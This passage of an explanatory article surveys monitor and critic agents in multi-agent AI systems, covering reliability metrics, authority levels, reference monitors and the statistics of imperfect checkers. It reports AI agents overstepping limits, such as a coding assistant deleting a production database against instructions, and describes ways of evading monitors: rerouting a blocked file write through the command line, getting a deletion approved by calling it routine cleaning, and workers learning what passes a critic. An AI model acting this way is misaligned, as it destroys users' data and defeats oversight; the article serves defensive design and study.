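# Monitor and Critic Agents in Multi-Agent AI Systems: What They Do and Whether They Improve Reliability

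## What do monitor and critic agents do, and how does their safety role differ from task work?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a computer's command line, sees the results and continues until it finishes a task. Ordinary software called the harness gives the model its tools and instructions and determines when to accept its work. Developers now often build systems out of several agents, and in many of these systems some agents do the task while others check their work.

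A worker is an agent that does part of the task itself. An orchestrator divides the task among workers and combines their results. A checker is any agent or program that examines a worker's output or actions. Some checkers, called critics, judge the quality of work and return findings to guide its revision. Others, called monitors, watch actions or messages for errors or forbidden conduct and may warn, block or halt.

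He, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, break each agent in a multi-agent system down into a language model, a set of tools and a profile. The profile, or system prompt, is the standing text that assigns the agent its role, such as planner, coder or verifier. A critic may differ from a coder only in its profile, with both running on the same model. The researchers also observe that most existing frameworks let an agent act on messages from other agents without verifying them. One agent's mistake therefore passes to the next unless the designer has added a checker between them.

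### One task, four agents

In an invented example, a shop owner asks a system with a planner, a coder, a critic and a monitor for a web page where customers can cancel an order and get a refund. The planner, coder and critic are modeled on a system described in an engineering post on harness design by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The monitor is modeled on one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

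The planner, which is also the orchestrator here, expands the owner's sentence into a specification that states which orders a customer may cancel, how much the shop refunds, and what the confirmation says. Before the coder writes any code, it agrees with the critic on what will count as done. For example, cancelling an unshipped order must refund exactly what the customer paid, and trying to cancel a shipped order must produce a refusal. In Anthropic's system, the two agents negotiate this contract by writing files for each other to read. The contract for one stage of an application for making video games had 27 criteria.

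The coder then edits files and runs commands, and the monitor reviews each command before it runs. Partway through, the coder needs a clean database for testing and issues a command that would empty the orders table in the shop's live database. The monitor blocks it, and the coder makes a test copy instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the real monitor similarly, as a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that reviews every tool call for destructive actions such as mass file deletion.

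When the coder reports that the page is ready, the critic opens it in a browser and tests it as a customer would. It cancels a £40 order that the customer paid for with £35 and a £5 voucher, and the page refunds £40. The critic checks the refund against the payment record, which is its oracle (the source of truth for checking work). It sends back a finding that refunds ignore vouchers. The coder fixes the fault, the critic repeats the test, and the harness accepts the work.

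The trajectory, the full record of the agents' steps, now includes two interventions. The critic improved the page, and the monitor prevented the loss of the shop's orders. Inspecting the finished page would not have revealed that loss, because the page could have worked perfectly without the orders. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of this kind, in which an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

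### Reliability is more than average accuracy

Developers usually report an agent's performance as a single number, the share of tasks it completes. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University use a broader notion of reliability, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide it into four properties, measured with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether users can tell from the agent's stated confidence when it is likely to fail. Safety, which they deliberately define narrowly, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

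Their formula for consistency of outcomes can distinguish between agents with the same average accuracy. For each task, let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. The score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. It is 1 when every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds in half its runs. Suppose one agent always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, while a second agent solves each of the ten in 80% of runs. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A user can learn which two tasks not to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any of the ten.

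Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average. They score safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. The shop's monitor is there to guard against rare catastrophes.

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and on a checked subset of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It ran every task five times. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately, but remained inconsistent from run to run. Two benchmarks with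 one harness each are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and the safety scores rely on a language model to judge the trajectories, with unknown errors. The study also excludes deliberate attacks, so a system that is reliable by its measures could still be easy to subvert.

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it runs alone. Checkers are largely an attempt to replace the human reviewer, but human review is imperfect too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve every command stop paying close attention.

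### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

Users judge a worker agent by what it produces. A checking agent produces only verdicts, and it can err by letting a mistake through or by stopping correct work.

| | The work is correct | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The checker passes it | Clean result | Miss, which looks like a clean result |
| The checker flags it | False alarm | Catch |

The catch rate is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because a checker can catch every error by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

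Claude Code's monitor shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. In Anthropic figures reported by the blog gu-log (2026), the monitor's first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, while the complete monitor flagged 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the complete monitor missed 17%. Developers who tune a monitor until it stops annoying people will tend to get fewer false alarms and more misses. Whether that improves the whole system depends on how often the worker agent errs and how serious each kind of mistake is.

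A checker's misses are also harder to notice than its false alarms. A false alarm gets noticed because somebody has to wait or complain, and a worker's own failure often shows up as a crashed page or a failed test. When a checker misses a fault, it reports no problem, just as it would if there were none, and the fault surfaces later or never. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, made the same point about teams of experts who test a computer system by trying to break into it. If such a team finds nothing, he wrote, "the security state of the system is unknown". Similarly, a monitor that has blocked nothing for a month may be useless, or the worker may have done nothing that needed blocking. To find out which, somebody has to test the monitor on known errors, either by planting faults or by labelling past trajectories by hand.

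A checker should have different access from a worker, which needs permission to change things. A checker's verdict is worth little without evidence. For example, a critic that read only the coder's summary of the refund page would never have found the voucher fault. Anthropic gave its critic control of a browser so that it could gather evidence by testing the running application and the state of its database. The critic does not need permission to alter the shop's live system. With that permission it could break the system, and usually nothing checks a checker's work.

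Giving a checker more text to read can expose it to prompt injection, instructions hidden in the text to redirect any model that reads it. The Decoder reports that, by design, Claude Code's monitor does not receive the results that tools return. This reduces its exposure to malicious text, but it may miss danger that only a tool's result would have revealed.

### The ladder of authority

Checkers differ most in their authority, which ranges from only commenting on the work to stopping the whole system.

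| Authority | What the checker may do | What it can prevent | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Record a remark or a warning | Only what somebody else acts on | Little beyond readers' time and attention |
| Request revision | Send work back with findings | Errors that the worker can repair once it knows of them | Correct work that the worker changes after a false alarm |
| Edit | Change the work itself | Errors that the worker cannot repair | Correct work, with nobody reviewing the change |
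| Veto | Refuse one result or one action | A bad release or an irreversible act | Legitimate work that has no other route |
| Halt | Stop the entire run | Further damage, even of a kind nobody foresaw | Everything in progress, including half-finished changes |

In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) examined five agent frameworks in which a critic could flag a dangerous plan, and found that the surrounding software logged the flag and ran the plan anyway. The designers had built the critic to improve the quality of answers and had never connected its flag to a mechanism for stopping the plan, so a more accurate critic would not have prevented dangerous plans from running.

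Requests for revision do apply the critic's findings to the work, and they suit faults like the voucher error. But each round can also make good work worse. In Anthropic's web design trials, a critic sent pages back for 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose, though the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one.

Letting a checker edit the work changes its role more than any other increase in authority. A critic that rewrites the refund code has become a worker, and another critic now needs to review that code. Designers who want independent review therefore have reason to skip editing authority and go directly from revision requests to vetoes.

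A monitor's veto can stop an irreversible action, such as emptying the live database, without necessarily ending the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that when the monitor blocks a risky action, the agent looks for another route, so a false alarm leads to a detour. But the new route may also lead to the outcome the monitor refused, so the veto is effective only if the monitor catches those routes too.

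Another difficulty is timing, which *Kairos* (2026) addresses with a design for a monitor that sits between an agent and the machine it runs on. A monitor that can only release or refuse an action must decide as soon as the agent proposes it. Whether the action is legitimate often depends on what the user intended, which the monitor can only guess, so it must err towards either refusing good work or releasing attacks. *Kairos* adds a third option, which is to hold the action. The agent's file changes go to a copy that only the agent can see, outgoing requests wait at the boundary, and the monitor applies or discards them later, when it has more information. In the shop, the coder could empty its copy of the orders table and carry on, and nothing would reach the live table until the monitor had seen what the coder was doing. The monitor must still release or refuse an action immediately if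 the agent needs its result at once from the outside world.

Halting is for cases where refusing individual actions is not enough. The Decoder reports that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code stops relying on its monitor and returns to asking the user for approval. A worker that is blocked repeatedly has probably misunderstood the task or come under someone else's influence, and another refusal won't fix either problem. A mistaken halt is also the most damaging kind of false alarm, because it can leave a database half converted or a payment taken but not recorded.

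How much authority a monitor or critic should have depends on how hard the worker's mistake would be to undo. It only needs to request a revision for a layout error on the shop's page, but it should be able to veto commands that affect live orders, or hold them where the system allows it.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has a much older idea of what a monitor with a veto must be like. In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and a permission such as "read"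 or "write" in each cell. In the shop's system, the coder's row would have only "read" under the live orders.

Anderson required that every access pass through the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, so that they could show it to be correct. He applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. Most of GCOS III ran with memory checks suspended, so some accesses escaped control. Even if all of GCOS III counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify. Teams of testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

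*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) applies the same requirements to current coding agents. Rules in a prompt, such as a line telling the coder never to touch the live database, meet none of them. The model receives its rules, the user's request and the contents of every file it opens as one stream of text. It cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry authority, so the check has to run outside the worker.

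A separate language-model checker does better, though unevenly. It can meet the requirement that every access pass through it, provided the harness sends it every action, but real products get this wrong. In experiments on Claude Code and two rival coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found access checks inside individual tools, so when the file-writing tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the command line instead.

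A checker can be made only partly resistant to tampering. The harness can run it as a separate program whose instructions the worker cannot edit. But if the checker is a language model, its verdict depends on the text it reads, and the worker supplies some of that text. Li and colleagues found a model-based permission monitor with this weakness. A worker under an attacker's influence could get the deletion of the orders table approved by describing it as routine cleaning, without altering the monitor.

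No current language-model checker can meet the requirement of demonstrable correctness. These checkers contain billions of learned numbers, compared with a few hundred thousand instructions in GCOS III, and no list of permissions defines the correct answer in each case. Developers can test a checker and report its catch rate, but they cannot show that it never fails.

Programs that apply fixed rules can come much closer to having the three classical properties. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a gate between the model and its tools that passes each call through four layers of fixed rules, any of which can refuse it. The paper claims that ARM has all three properties: it is the only path to the tools, it runs as a separate process, and people can analyse each layer on its own. The first claim holds only if the deployment leaves no other path. *Tether* (2026) goes further on correctness,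 with a policy engine written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. *Tether* presents this engine as an alternative to the second language model that many commercial harnesses now use to review commands.

Fixed rules work only on actions that are clearly defined. *Tether* points out that earlier gates assumed structured calls with known meanings, whereas a command line accepts text that can do almost anything. Developers can sometimes extend what the rules cover. *ConfGuard* (2026), a gate for agents that plan the maintenance of industrial machines, tests whether the values an agent submits are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. But a list of permitted accesses can't show that a refund should leave out the voucher, or that the coder misread the owner's request. Those checks need judgement, and a checker that uses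 judgement will have an error rate, while a rule-based gate may come with a proof. A system that needs both kinds of checking is better off using both, with the power to stop irreversible actions given to the checker that people can verify.

### A team of rivals

Anderson's remedy for untrusted programs was a single gate that people could prove correct. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) instead assume that every part of the system will sometimes fail, and they try to keep the parts from failing together. They draw on the company office and on psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safety measure is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

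The argument for giving agents opposed aims is that a lone agent both does the work and decides when it is complete, so nothing checks it if it stops too early. Dividing the roles lets a planner push for a clear and complete plan, an executor for something practical, and a critic for correctness. Work advances only when it satisfies all of them. Each critic can veto work in its own field, because in a majority vote generalists could overrule the one specialist that had seen the error.

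Isotopes AI, the researchers' employer, built a financial analysis system on this design, with more than 50 agents. The planner writes the acceptance criteria before work starts, and a person approves them. Agents that write code cannot approve it, even when it passes automated tests. If a critic rejects the result, the team tries again under the same plan, and after repeated rejections the problem goes to the user. Writers and critics run on models from different companies. In one session, the system was matching nine invoices against a record of expenses. A critic noticed that the code reading the healthcare invoices had produced a tidy table with no invoice numbers, and the code passed only on the fourth attempt. Without that veto, the later steps would have run on the incomplete data without raising an error.

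Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 sessions with real customers. The work passed at the first attempt in 130 sessions. In another 344, critics of code and charts sent work back and eventually approved it. Seven more succeeded after review by a final critic of the overall output, and users rejected the remaining 41. The success rate was therefore 92.1%, which the researchers compare with a "base error rate" of 75%.

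The 75% figure is the weak point because it counts all 392 sessions in which the work did not pass at the first attempt, and nobody independently established how many of those attempts were wrong. A critic that rejected correct work would raise both the apparent error rate and its own apparent catch rate. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. Success means that the user did not reject the result, so an error that both the critics and the user missed counts as a success. The researchers also find that the product of the successive layers' failure rates matches the share of sessions that users rejected. This match is not evidence that the layers fail independently, because the rates come from the same counts, which cancel to 41 out of 522 whatever the critics did.

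The reported overhead of 38.6% is the share of spending in those 392 sessions that went to second and later attempts. These retries added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. Neither figure isolates what the critics cost on the first pass.

The paper includes a small direct comparison on one reconciliation task, in which a single agent found the right answer in 6 of 10 trials and the team in 18 of 20. If the two designs were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the team's favour about 8% of the time. The team also differed in its planning, code execution, retries and choice of models, so attributing the gain to the critics would require an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call the comparison illustrative. All the evidence comes from the company's own product in one field. It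 is reasonable evidence that such a system can work commercially, but much weaker evidence that opposed aims are the reason.

### Another fallible model under a different prompt?

Sceptics can reply that the rivalry is mostly figurative. An auditor in a real company has a salary and a reputation at stake, while a critic agent is only prompted to look for mistakes and may run on the same model that made them. Backslash Security, a security vendor, raises this doubt in a blog post about Claude Code's monitor, asking whether one model can guard another.

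Anthropic's experience gives this doubt some support. In early runs, its critic found genuine faults but then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the critic missed some faults in less accessible features. He still found it far easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make a worker critical of its own output, which suggests that a different prompt helps, at least after someone has refined it.

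A test of self-checking by the Isotopes AI team seems to support the same conclusion. The team took five trials in which a single agent had found the correct answer and asked it to verify its work. In three of them, the agent switched to a wrong answer, which shows that a bare request to check again can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Because every trial began with a correct answer, the test could not show how often such a request would fix an error.

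The objection is strongest against a critic that runs on the worker's model and has only the worker's own account to go on. How much a shared model matters has to be settled by experiment, but the evidence a critic can reach matters whatever model it runs on. Any checker that looked at the table could have noticed the missing invoice numbers, even a few lines of ordinary code. The shop's critic caught the voucher error because it cancelled an order and compared the refund with the payment record, which the coder had not done. An exact copy of the coder could have caught the error the same way.

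## When can an imperfect checker make a system more reliable?

The shop's critic caught a wrong refund, but a false alarm about a correct refund might have led the coder to break it. Three small models compare such gains and losses: one for whole tasks, one for tasks made of many steps, and one for a checker that can only accept or reject. All three use these symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
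| F | Failure rate: the share of tasks that fail without the checker |
| R | Recovery rate: the share of those failures that succeed with the checker |
| D | Disruption rate: the share of successes that fail with the checker |
| s | The chance that the worker gets a single step right |
| c | Catch rate |
| f | False-alarm rate |
| x | The chance that the worker fixes an error once the checker has caught it |
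| b | The chance that a false alarm leads the worker to break something correct |

### Whole tasks

Suppose a developer runs the same set of tasks twice, once without the checker and once with it. A share F of the tasks fails in the first run, and the checker rescues a share R of those, for a gain of F·R. The remaining share, 1 − F, succeeds in the first run, and the checker spoils a share D of it. So

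change in success = F·R − (1 − F)·D.

The change is positive only when F is greater than D/(R + D), or equivalently, when the ratio of failures to successes is greater than D/R. If a checker is four times as likely to disrupt a good run as to rescue a bad one, it improves reliability only when the worker fails more than four times as often as it succeeds.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use this formula to decide whether to switch a critic on. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, they estimated R ≈ 0.12 and D ≈ 0.56, which put the threshold at 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The agent was failing about 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The pilot did not measure an agent that fails only 30% of the time, but with the same R and D, rescues would add 3.6 points, disruptions would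 subtract 39.2, and success would fall from 70% to about 34%.

The pilot's observed gain was 4.7 points. The close match with the formula is not evidence for it, because the formula was calculated from the pilot's own counts, and a real test needs new tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best variant of the critic gained 2.8 points, so the pilot's estimate had the right direction but only roughly the right size. A pilot this small could hardly have been more precise, because an agent that fails 89% of 50 tasks succeeds on only five or six per run, and D is estimated entirely from those. The decision to switch the critic on was safer than the estimate behind it, because if the true D were anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the threshold would lie between 71% and 87%, still below the agent's 89% failure rate.

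The formula also treats R and D as fixed properties of the checker and worker, but they may not be, for two reasons. The first is chance. If the agent in the earlier example, which solves every task in 80% of runs, is run twice without a checker, 80% of the first run's failures "recover" in the second and 20% of its successes are "disrupted". The two effects cancel in the net change (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0), but each rate could be mistaken for the effect of a checker. To the extent that chance produced the pilot's D of 0.56, an agent that fails less often would have a lower D, and the 36-point loss above is too pessimistic. Running the unchecked system twice would show how much of each rate is due to chance.

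The other reason is that the rates are specific to a particular worker on particular tasks. Vasudev and colleagues found that the rates differ a good deal between models and domains, and warn against estimating them on question answering and then deploying the critic on coding.

A checker whose rates stay the same can go from useful to harmful when the worker improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker rescues half of all failures (R = 0.5). If the worker fails 10% of tasks, the checker improves reliability only if it spoils less than about 5.6% of the successes. If a better model cuts the failure rate to 2%, that limit drops to about 1%. The remaining failures are probably the hard ones, so R is likely to fall too.

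### Chains of steps

The whole-task model leaves open where R and D come from. For a single step the answer is simple. To rescue a wrong step, the checker has to catch the error and the worker has to fix it, so R = c·x. To ruin a correct step, the checker has to raise a false alarm and the worker has to break something in response, so D = f·b. The chance that the step ends up right is then

s′ = s(1 − f·b) + (1 − s)·c·x.

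In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) derives this equation for a commercial business-analysis agent and extends it to tasks of *n* dependent steps, all of which must be correct. Such a task succeeds with probability sⁿ without a checker and s′ⁿ with one.

A worker that gets 95% of steps right finishes 60% of ten-step tasks correctly on its own. We then add a checker that catches 60% of errors, and we assume that the worker fixes 75% of the errors caught and that 30% of false alarms end in damage. All these values are illustrative. The last three columns convert the results back into whole-task rates.

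| False-alarm rate per step | Success per step | Success over ten steps | R, whole task | D, whole task | Threshold for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95.0% | 60% | – | – | – |
| 0% | 97.3% | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 95.8% | 65% | 34% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 41% | 23% | 46% | 67% |

The worker's 40% failure rate is above the threshold when the checker raises false alarms on 5% of correct steps and below it when the checker does so on 20%. The break-even false-alarm rate is about 8%. That limit is surprisingly strict for a checker that catches most errors, because the worker produces nineteen correct steps for every wrong one, giving the checker nineteen times as many chances to do harm as good. False alarms also accumulate across steps. At a 5% rate, about 40% of flawless ten-step runs would have at least one.

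Dastidar also reports measured rates, but for whole spreadsheet tasks rather than single steps. On 397 tasks, the checker flagged 8 of the 40 wrong results (c = 0.20) and none of the 357 correct ones, and the worker repaired 6 of those 8 (x = 0.75). Dastidar notes that the model's predicted gain of 1.5 points matches the six tasks rescued, but the two have to match because the prediction is calculated from the same counts (40 × 8/40 × 6/8 = 6). When the worker is already good, a checker that flags few results can help as much as one that flags more. In the illustrative chain, a checker with Dastidar's rates at every step would raise ten-step success from 60% to 65%, the same as the checker in the table that catches three times as many errors but raises false alarms on 5% of correct steps.

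Dastidar infers that a helpful checker helps more on longer chains. This follows from the equation if the gain is measured as a ratio. With false alarms on 5% of correct steps, the checker multiplies the success rate by 1.09 over ten steps and by 1.54 over fifty. In percentage points, however, the gain is 5 at ten steps, 7 at twenty and 4 at fifty. It falls at fifty because the task nearly always fails at that length, with or without the checker. Dastidar describes the prediction as untested, which is true of both versions.

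Multiplying the steps' success rates together also assumes that errors occur independently, which is often untrue of agents. An agent that misreads the request at step one may carry the misreading through all ten steps. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical work on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives limits that hold without independence. Ten steps that are each right 95% of the time can produce a success rate as high as 95%, if all the errors fall in the same few runs, or as low as 50%, if no run contains more than one error. The 60% in the example falls between these limits. The checker's job also depends on how the errors are related. When one early mistake causes all the later ones, catching it saves the whole task, but catching only the later ones may save nothing.

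The equation omits two more things that happen in practice. A worker may notice its own earlier mistake and go back, so a wrong step doesn't always make the task fail. An error that the checker misses can also make the following steps harder, so s falls as the run goes on.

### Accepting or rejecting finished work

A checker that can only veto decides whether to release the work but can't change it. Suppose a worker produces 1,000 answers, 600 of them right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones (f = 0.10 and c = 0.70). It accepts 540 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% of all the answers.

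The calculation is easier to extend in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds were 600 to 400, or 1.5, and after the check they are 540 to 120, or 4.5. The checker has multiplied them by 3, which is 90% divided by 30%. This quotient is the checker's likelihood ratio, and in the shared notation it is

(1 − f)/(1 − c).

Aksu calls the multiplication the verification odds law and proves it in one line from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a share, so odds of 4.5 become 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

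The ratio is above 1 whenever the checker flags wrong work more often than right work. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a correcting checker, because a veto cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, though it can still discard a right answer. In the example, the checker delivers 540 right answers where the unchecked worker delivered 600, so a user who needs an answer every time gets worse service. A veto helps only where giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Aksu borrows a rule for this from the statistician C. K. Chow, which is to release the work only if the chance that it is right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of no answer to the cost of a wrong one. If a wrong refund costs the shop ten times as much as passing the case to a person, the threshold is 90%, and an answer that is 82% likely to be right should go to a person.

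When a checker acts as a gate, misses do most of the harm, whereas in the chain of steps false alarms did. Halving the misses, from 30% of wrong answers to 15%, doubles the likelihood ratio from 3 to 6, while eliminating false alarms raises it only to 3.3. The measured results for the spreadsheet checker show the same difference between roles. It was close to ideal as a corrector because it never disturbed correct work. As a gate, it has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, and the results it confirmed were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% before the check. A checker tuned for one role may therefore do poorly in the other, for reasons its accuracy score does not show.

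Most systems retry rejected work, which complicates the odds law. If every attempt has a fresh 60% chance of success, accepted work stays 82% right, and the worker needs about 1.5 attempts per accepted answer. But suppose the worker always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the other 40%. Each retry on a task it can't solve gives a wrong answer another 30% chance of being accepted. With up to three attempts per task, accepted work is only about 70% right. With unlimited retries, every task is eventually accepted and the figure falls to 60%. A cap on retries therefore limits this loss of accuracy as well as spending.

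### A second checker

The odds law looks most powerful when an answer must pass several checks. A second checker with the same rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would pass 486 of the 540 right answers and 36 of the 120 wrong ones. The odds would rise from 4.5 to 13.5, and 93% of accepted work would be right, above the shop's 90% bar. In Aksu's example, five independent checks with a ratio of 4 raise accuracy from 55% to 99.9%. A majority vote over repeated attempts by the same worker would need about 1,400 attempts to reach that level.

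*Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), a companion report, reproduces the pattern in a simulation where two checks raise reliability from 55% to 98%. The simulation uses no real language model and draws its verdicts at random from assumed rates, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether actual checkers behave this way.

The key assumption is that the checkers are independent. Among wrong answers, the second checker must be just as likely to accept those the first accepted as those it rejected, and the same must hold among right answers. A perfect copy of the first checker violates this assumption. It accepts the same 660 answers, so 82% of accepted answers are still right. Real pairs fall between these extremes, and the gain depends on the second checker's likelihood ratio on answers the first has already accepted. If it accepts 95% of the right answers in that group and 70% of the wrong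 ones (again illustrative), its ratio there is only 1.36, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 82% to 86%. The same checker might look as good as the first on its own test set.

The measured errors of real models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 items and asked whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more equally correlated models could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

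The most relevant result for stacked checks is that when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the sentences. But a test in which judges chose the better of two responses gave almost the same result, with nine votes worth 2.0 independent votes.

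*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a separate study, reports a somewhat milder figure, finding that the votes of ten openly available models are worth about 3.5 independent votes. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Using a second checker from another company therefore does not guarantee that its likelihood ratio stays the same after the first check.

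A theorem in *Odds Law* shows that however many checkers examine the same evidence, their combined verdict cannot be more reliable than the best possible judgement from that evidence. That limit does not apply to a checker with evidence the others lack, such as the shop's payment record. Such a checker can be worth having even when the averages suggest otherwise. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) finds that overall measures of independence can miss a benefit concentrated in a small, identifiable group of cases. For example, if the payment record settles only the refunds that involve vouchers, and the other critics get those wrong, it barely changes the average correlation but can correct those errors.

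### Running the same check again

A cheaper option is to run one checker several times and take the majority verdict. Whether this works depends on whether the checker repeats the same mistakes. Suppose the earlier checker, which accepts 30% of wrong answers, has an independent 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer on every run. A majority of three runs then accepts 22% of them, and a majority of nine accepts 10%. If the checker instead accepts the same 30% every time and always rejects the rest, a majority of nine runs still accepts 30%. A test that runs the checker once per answer finds the same catch rate in both cases, but running it twice on each answer shows whether its verdicts change.

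Lu (2026) proves a general version in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. The theorem assumes that the checker accepts any given piece of work with a probability of either at least two thirds or at most one third. If a single run is replaced by the majority verdict of N independent runs, with N odd, the probability that this majority differs from the checker's usual verdict is at most e^(−N/18). The 18 comes from applying a standard bound on averages of independent trials to the gap of at least one sixth between the checker's acceptance probability and one half. The bound is loose for small N, but it shrinks exponentially as N grows.

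The other half of the theorem is that repetition doesn't change which work the checker accepts more often than not. In Lu's worked example, a checker accepts a certain wrong answer a quarter of the time, and a majority of three runs cuts this to 5/32, or 16%. If the checker instead accepts the wrong answer three quarters of the time, the majority of three accepts it 27/32 of the time, or 84%. Repetition makes the checker more consistent, so it also makes the checker more consistently wrong about the errors it usually misses. A critic that has no information about vouchers will approve the £40 refund on every run, and the shop owner may conclude from its unanimous approvals that the code is sound.

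How the system combines the runs also matters. If it accepts the work as soon as any of three runs approves, the wrong answer that passed a quarter of the time now passes 58% of the time (37/64). A harness that re-runs a check after a rejection and stops at the first approval follows this rule, though few designers would choose it deliberately.

Lu's theorem also requires the checker's runs to be independent of one another for any given piece of work. Repeated calls to a language model nearly meet this condition if they differ only in the random choice of words, but not if a later run can read an earlier verdict or if all the runs depend on the same faulty search result.

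### A worker that learns what passes

All three models treat the worker's errors as fixed. But in many systems the worker revises its answer until the critic stops objecting, and a developer may also train the worker on the critic's approval. The remaining errors are then increasingly ones the critic can't detect. Aksu analyzes the extreme case, in which the worker searches for wrong answers that the checker will accept. The relevant likelihood ratio then uses the checker's acceptance rate for the most persuasive wrong answers instead of its average rate for wrong answers. If the checker accepts the most persuasive ones as often as it accepts right answers, the ratio is 1 and the check adds nothing, however well the checker did on ordinary mistakes. A program that verifies mathematical proofs resists this kind of search because a false theorem has no valid proof, but there is no such assurance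 with a language-model critic.

A likelihood ratio measured before deployment can therefore decay even if the checker stays the same. In *Maestro Order*, Aksu recommends continually re-estimating the ratio from cases where the truth later comes out, such as through a failed test or a spot check by a person, and giving a checker less weight as its ratio drifts towards 1. A telling sign of trouble is that the checkers unanimously approve more and more work while the results get worse.

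## Do critics improve the results of ordinary tasks?

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about whether critics help with everyday work, such as fixing a bug or writing a script. In one, a separate critic raised coding agents' success rates by several percentage points with little overhead. In the other, models that reviewed finished code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

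Both experiments used agents that can run code and look at the result. The best-known early paper on the subject, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that the models of the time could not correct their own reasoning unaided, but this finding is now mostly of historical interest.

### How much failure comes from poor checking?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Expert annotators read the systems' conversation records and sorted the failures into 14 types, which fall into three groups. Specification problems, such as agents disregarding the task description or their own role, made up 41.8% of failures. Poor coordination between agents made up 36.9%, and task verification problems made up 21.3%. The last group includes runs that stopped too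 early as well as missing, incomplete and wrong checks, so faulty checking alone accounts for less than 21.3%.

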